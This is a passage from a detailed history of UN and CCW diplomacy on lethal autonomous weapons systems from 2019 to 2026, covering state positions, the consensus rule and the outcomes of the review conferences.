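Pakistan said on 29 October that the CCW process "can only be sustained if it yields concrete results", and that those results had to address the concerns of all states. It again suggested involving the Conference on Disarmament.

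Liechtenstein went furthest, saying on 17 October that bringing the GGE's discussions to the General Assembly "might be commensurate to the urgency" that the Secretary-General and many states saw in the issue. Lithuania wanted discussions on new technologies and conventional weapons to remain within the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already said in Geneva that the First Committee was a possible alternative to the CCW. In New York, its speaker dismissed further guiding principles as "a form of diplomatic treading water".

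A vote alone would not have been enough to move the talks. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin noted that a separate process, like the one that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, would need a state willing to lead and fund it. At the end of 2019, it was unclear which state might do so.

### The disrupted year

The GGE had planned to meet in June and August 2020, but the pandemic forced it to cancel the June session. Its members then argued about how to continue. Most, including France and the United States, were willing to meet fully or partly online. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and unequal access to technology. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's survey of the 2020 talks for the institute, reports that Russia wanted to postpone everything until delegates could meet in person.

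The GGE eventually agreed to hold two hybrid sessions, and the first took place from 21 to 25 September. Russia did not attend. It was Russia's first absence since the GGE began, and Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* (2020) found no public explanation. Bruun suggested that some states, Russia in particular, may have used the dispute over formats to halt the process. The practical complaints were not necessarily a pretext, however, since Pakistan and Venezuela shared them and wanted a treaty. Russia's absence made any agreement reached that week less valuable, because Russia could still object when the group came to adopt recommendations.

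Written contributions partly made up for the lost time. The new chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments how they would put the principles into practice. Finland and France considered them ready for states to apply at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted more work on them. The disagreement was partly about whether a treaty should follow, because states that could implement the principles nationally might see less need for one.

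### October 2020: the positions harden

The First Committee's speeches in October 2020 came two weeks after the September session. Brazil repeated its warning about the "historical window" and called a binding instrument "the best option to ensure human control over critical functions". It also listed its efforts to keep the discussion going, including the Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems in February and a September exercise for Latin American and Caribbean states, which the UN's disarmament research institute ran with Brazilian support. Brazil presented this work as a contribution to the GGE and to the 2021 Review Conference.

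Austria said that the time to prevent weapons without human control "through a legally binding norm is now". It planned an international conference in Vienna in 2021, if the pandemic allowed, and invited every state. Its foreign minister had announced the conference in the General Assembly on 26 September, the day after the GGE session closed. Bruun saw this as a possible sign that the discussion was moving beyond the CCW. Austria would not need consensus in Geneva to hold the conference, though it did not say that the conference would negotiate a treaty.

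Ireland defended consensus within the UN system as "the most effective way" to deal with LAWS, because it wanted the states likely to develop them to take part. Russia's absence three weeks earlier showed why a forum should include such states, but also that the consensus rule could not make them attend.

Poland doubted that binding instruments could keep up with fast-changing technology and preferred transparency and confidence-building measures. It had said almost the same in 2019. The objection is strong against a treaty that lists particular technologies, which might soon become obsolete, but weaker against a duty of control like the one Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed. The Philippines evidently thought the problem could be solved, since it asked for a binding instrument that was "robust and future-proof".

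The Netherlands read more into the principles than they contained. It said they reflected a common understanding that people "must have some form of control" over autonomous weapons, to ensure compliance with humanitarian and human rights law. The principles mention a human chain of command and control but do not require control over the weapon itself, and they do not mention human rights law. Most states probably shared the Dutch view, but the United States had resisted that wording. The Non-Aligned Movement's CCW members had become slightly less supportive. They now took note of the adoption of the GGE's 2019 report, which they had welcomed the year before, and repeated their call for a binding instrument.

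China again supported talks in the CCW "with the purpose of negotiating a legally-binding international instrument", though this time the extract does not mention definitions. Russia spoke on 9 October. The United Nations' *Opening General Debate, First Committee Warns of New Arms Race* (2020) summarises its remarks on nuclear arms control and weapons in space, but does not mention LAWS or the session Russia had missed.

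### Chile's absence from the lists

Chile is missing from the campaign's lists for both years, but the 2019 list also omits Pakistan, which the same page quotes at length. *States Must Galvanize Counter-Trafficking Action, First Committee Delegates Stress* (United Nations, 2019) does not list Chile among the speakers in the conventional weapons debate on 24 October 2019, though Chile could have raised the subject at other meetings.

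Chile remained active in Geneva, where it took part in the parties' debate on LAWS in November 2019 and joined Austria and Costa Rica in September 2020 in arguing that treaty negotiations should begin. It also presented a list of what it considered points of agreement, including the need for legally binding rules. Not every state accepted the list, but most welcomed the attempt to find consensus, according to Bruun. Chile therefore still supported the aim of its 2018 proposal with Austria and Brazil, even if other states gave the speeches in New York. The Non-Aligned Movement's call for a treaty also covered Chile.

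### The postponed November meetings

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia had returned to chair the GGE, and on 12 October his country told the First Committee that it hoped for "more considerable results" at the second session in November. Pandemic restrictions in Geneva then forced the GGE to postpone that session, and the group produced no report for 2020. The parties also moved their annual meeting from November to 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. That meeting was to decide how many days the GGE would have in 2021 to finish its recommendations for the Review Conference.

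## 2021: the last debate before the Review Conference, and the outcome

The First Committee opened its 2021 session on 4 October, three days after the GGE finished the second of its three sessions that year. The third would begin on 2 December, and the CCW's Sixth Review Conference on 13 December. The First Committee debate was therefore the last time governments could state their demands in New York before the conference that would decide what the GGE did next.

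### The year's work in Geneva

According to a United Nations press summary, the CCW parties gave the GGE twenty days in 2021, the most their 2019 decision allowed. Marc Pecsteen of Belgium chaired the group, which met from 3 to 13 August and from 24 September to 1 October, leaving five days for December. It had to agree on recommendations for the Review Conference by then.

Austria, Brazil and Chile, which had made a proposal of their own in August 2018, submitted a joint paper with Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand that combined prohibitions with positive obligations. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that people could not meaningfully control, and would have to take measures to keep people in control of the rest. A weapon that revised its own targets in ways its operators could not foresee would probably be prohibited. The ship's missile-defence gun would probably be subject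 only to the positive obligations, since its crew can confine it and switch it off.

Austria also held the conference it had announced the year before. It took place online on 15 and 16 September. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister both called for new international law, according to Article 36's *International law and safeguarding human control* (2021).

### A crowded debate

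The thematic debate returned in October 2021 after a year's absence, but in compressed form. The committee combined nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, outer space and conventional weapons in one debate, so speakers had only a few minutes to cover both LAWS and nuclear weapons. Governments had five minutes and groups seven, according to the verbatim record in the United Nations' *First Committee, 11th meeting* (2021). On 18 October the chair cut off the Caribbean Community's speaker mid-sentence.

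To make up for this, the committee accepted written statements and published them together. The United Nations' *Compendium of submissions* (2021) is 246 pages long and came out on 6 December, during the GGE's final session. The United States, Russia, India, the United Kingdom, France and Germany contributed. A government that left LAWS out of its speech may still have covered the subject in writing.

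There is no reliable count of the states that raised LAWS in 2021. The campaign's table ends in 2020, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2021* (2021) lists speakers by day, not by subject. UN press officers counted more than 80 speakers in the first thematic debate, but that figure includes speakers on every kind of weapon.

### What Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for

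On 13 October, Alexander Kmentt of Austria said that after five years of expert deliberations, the international community must make an unequivocal commitment to keep humans in control of LAWS. This wording comes from a UN press summary, *Delegates Highlight Disarmament Crisis Marked by Proliferating Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Austria had asked for a "legally binding norm" a year earlier, but the phrase does not appear in the summary. Its absence is weak evidence that Austria had softened its position, because press officers paraphrase, Kmentt spoke mostly about nuclear weapons, and Austria's foreign minister had called for new law just four weeks before.

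Brazil's delegate, Tainã Leite Novaes, made a more immediate request that day, asking that the GGE's agenda include recommendations on ensuring that humans retain control of such systems. The parties had already told the group to produce recommendations, so Brazil was in effect asking that these cover human control as well as procedure.

Chile made only one national statement, in the general debate on 6 October, and none in either thematic debate. Its aims are clearer from its work in Geneva, where it was now working closely with Brazil and Mexico. The three submitted a paper to the GGE in 2021 on the elements of a framework that would lead to a legally binding instrument. Austria, which had been the third partner in 2018, did not sign that paper, although all four countries had joined the seven-state paper.

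Ireland's two speeches show how much a state's wording could vary with the occasion. On 7 October, in the general debate, Jim Kelly expressed concern about the "considerable ethical, moral and legal dilemmas" of autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 5th meeting* (2021). Six days later, Kelly told the committee that states must not develop, deploy or use systems without human control. That amounts to a prohibition, though the press summary does not show what legal form Ireland wanted.

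Cuba said states must fully regulate autonomous weapons. Italy wanted human control over any existing or future weapon system, especially when the system used lethal force. Its position covers far more weapons than one limited to fully autonomous systems, but does not specify how much control is enough.

### The ASEAN text and the Red Cross proposals

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) made the most explicit call for a treaty, in a written statement that Cambodia submitted on behalf of the ten members. They called for "a robust and future-proof legally-binding instrument", using the same adjectives as the Philippines had in 2020. This was unusually firm for a group statement, although some of the members, including Indonesia, were not parties to the CCW.

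The sentence is less clear in context. ASEAN first discusses improvised explosive devices, then LAWS and the danger that armed groups might acquire them, and then asks for an instrument to counter "these threats". It may have meant one treaty for both subjects or a treaty on LAWS alone. Its concern with armed groups also differs from Austria's concern with human control. A treaty would not bind such groups directly, but it could make the weapons harder for them to obtain by restricting what states produce and sell.

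The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered the most detailed proposals. In May 2021 it said it wanted states to adopt two legally binding prohibitions, in addition to the limits and human supervision it had proposed in 2020. One would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the other would ban those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's limits would also cover how long, on what scale and in what situations forces use them, for instance by allowing use only where no civilians are present.

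Under these rules, a navy could probably keep a gun that shoots down missiles at sea, but an army could not install a similar gun at a border to fire at people autonomously. In October, the ICRC told the First Committee that this was a "critical juncture in multilateral disarmament efforts" (*Statement at 76th United Nations General Assembly, First Committee General debate*, 2021).

### The United States, Russia, India and three European powers

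The governments whose agreement mattered most in December said little about LAWS on 13 October. The United Nations summaries of the American, Russian, Indian and German speeches do not mention the subject. France's ambassador, Yann Hwang, said that France would chair the Review Conference, but the summary of his speech records no view on autonomous weapons.

Aidan Liddle of the United Kingdom said the country was involved in negotiating a normative framework on LAWS within the CCW. If the summary is accurate, "negotiating" overstated the GGE's work, because the group still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

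These governments' positions are clearer from the Geneva talks, where the United States, Russia and India still opposed a binding instrument. France and Germany had moved beyond their political declaration and now proposed a two-part framework like that of the seven states. States would renounce lethal weapons that operated completely outside human control and would regulate the others. The Franco-German prohibition would have covered fewer systems than the seven states' prohibition, because a weapon can be under some human control without being under meaningful control. The two governments also did not insist on a treaty.

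Russia and India objected to binding rules on autonomous weapons, but not to binding arms control in general. On the same day, Russia asked for a legally binding instrument to keep weapons out of space, and India said it was willing to turn its nuclear no-first-use pledge into "multilateral legal arrangements".

### Was it a deadlock?

The UN press summary of 14 October, *Delegates Stress Need to Forge Convergence Out of Differences over Disarmament, Non-proliferation*, refers to "the current disarmament deadlock". The phrase describes disarmament as a whole, above all nuclear weapons, and not the CCW.

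Speakers who mentioned the CCW that month used milder language. Spain encouraged the GGE to make progress, and the Philippines looked forward to progress at the Review Conference. Ireland wanted the convention to remain "responsive to emerging challenges", which suggests it was worried but had not given up. Poland appealed to the parties, as others had in 2017, to pay their contributions on time and in full.

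The Non-Aligned Movement came closer to identifying the cause on 18 October, in a statement on the disarmament bodies generally. It said the main difficulty was "the lack of political will on the part of some States". It also asked governments to respect the rules of procedure of the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The movement blamed the way some states used the rules and did not ask to change them.

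### The case for the consensus rule

The main defence of the rule is that a treaty on LAWS needs the participation of the states able to build them, as Finland and Ireland had argued in earlier years. The nuclear ban treaty, which entered into force in January 2021, supports this argument. Governments had negotiated it by majority vote, but no nuclear-armed state had joined, and the United Kingdom told the committee on 13 October that it would not support the treaty.

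Consensus, however, had not brought the main military powers to agree to any binding rules on LAWS. They had taken part in the GGE since 2017, apart from Russia's absence in September 2020, and had accepted only general principles. A treaty without them could still bind its own members, and it might make the weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies. It is uncertain how much this would achieve, since a large military power can develop the software at home.

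Voting can also damage the body that uses it. In April 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to suspend some of Syria's rights. In October, Russia told the First Committee that the treaty's organisation had become divided and politicised, and South Africa regretted its move away from consensus. Norway defended the decision as legitimate. If a majority in the CCW won a vote on LAWS, it might similarly lose the cooperation of the states it had outvoted.

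Defenders of the consensus rule also say that the CCW balances military needs with humanitarian concerns, as Pakistan had argued in 2017 and the Guiding Principles affirm. Consensus is supposed to keep either side from overriding the other, but in practice it favors governments that want no new rules. If the parties fail to agree, states remain free to develop autonomous weapons, so these governments get their way by objecting, while a government that wants a prohibition gains nothing by objecting. This matters more when the technology is advancing quickly, because armed forces acquire more systems each year without agreement and will be reluctant to give them up.

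### The case against it

Critics of the rule object that a few states can hold back the rest, as Liechtenstein complained in 2018. According to the United Nations summary, South Africa made a similar point about nuclear weapons on 13 October 2021, when it objected to shielding a handful of governments to the detriment of everyone else.

Russia itself used this argument when the United States was objecting, though treaty supporters could have said much the same about Russia and LAWS. In a joint statement with China, read out on 7 October, Russia complained that talks on a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention had not resumed "despite the wishes of the overwhelming majority". The two governments blamed the United States for abandoning those talks in 2001.

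The CCW has produced binding rules by consensus before, which is the best reply to the critics. The parties adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. But neither required the major powers to renounce a technology they expected to become central to their forces. Joining a protocol is also optional, so a state did not need a veto to avoid being bound, though it might still want one because a treaty that most countries had joined would put pressure on those outside.

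### The December report

The GGE met again from 2 to 8 December, after the October debate. On the first day, Chile, Brazil and Mexico spoke early, and Sierra Leone spoke for a group of eleven states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). The United States rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

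Pecsteen had drafted possible recommendations, including passages on prohibitions and on human control. Every passage needed consensus, so the group removed one contested passage after another, and its final report was largely procedural. Brazil did not get the recommendations on human control that it had asked for in October.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Some put most of the blame on Russia, while others also name the United States, India or Israel. They differ partly because they define responsibility differently. All four states opposed negotiating a treaty, but a state can do that and still accept a report with some substance. The question is also hard to settle because the consensus rule leaves no roll call, and one government's open objection can spare others from making their own. The case against Russia is the strongest, since the accounts agree that it was responsible.

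### The Sixth Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December under Hwang's presidency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to agree on an ambitious plan to restrict certain autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*, Nigeria spoke for thirteen states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, and Chile delivered a statement on 16 December for itself, Brazil and Mexico.

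The parties agreed only that the GGE should meet for ten days in 2022, half as many as in 2021, to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The decision did not open treaty negotiations. It cited the CCW's existing protocols as an example, so treaty supporters could keep proposing a new protocol, but it also allowed other options.

### The First Committee after 2021

Austria returned to the committee the following October with a much larger group. On 21 October 2022 Kmentt delivered the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* describes it as the first such statement in the General Assembly. France, Germany and Finland joined it, as did Australia, which in 2019 had considered existing law sufficient. Chile also joined, but Brazil does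 not appear in its alphabetical place in the list. The statement presented a combination of prohibitions and regulations as the way forward. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* says the drafters sought broad appeal by emphasising common ground and leaving contentious issues unresolved.

The committee approved its first separate resolution on LAWS on 1 November 2023, when Egypt's delegate argued that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Egypt was still outside the CCW but could vote in the committee. Further resolutions followed, including one adopted on 29 October 2026 with 163 votes in favour. The votes showed how many governments wanted action, but the resolutions did not bind the CCW.

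The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on 21 November, several hours past its planned close. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The parties agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country supporting new law said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

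Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a commentary sympathetic to a treaty, describes how the text changed during the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters first replaced the protocol with an "instrument" whose legal status the parties would settle later. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were out of the text. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with "elaborate" and the consensus condition the same as in 2021. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result. According to Farge, some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.
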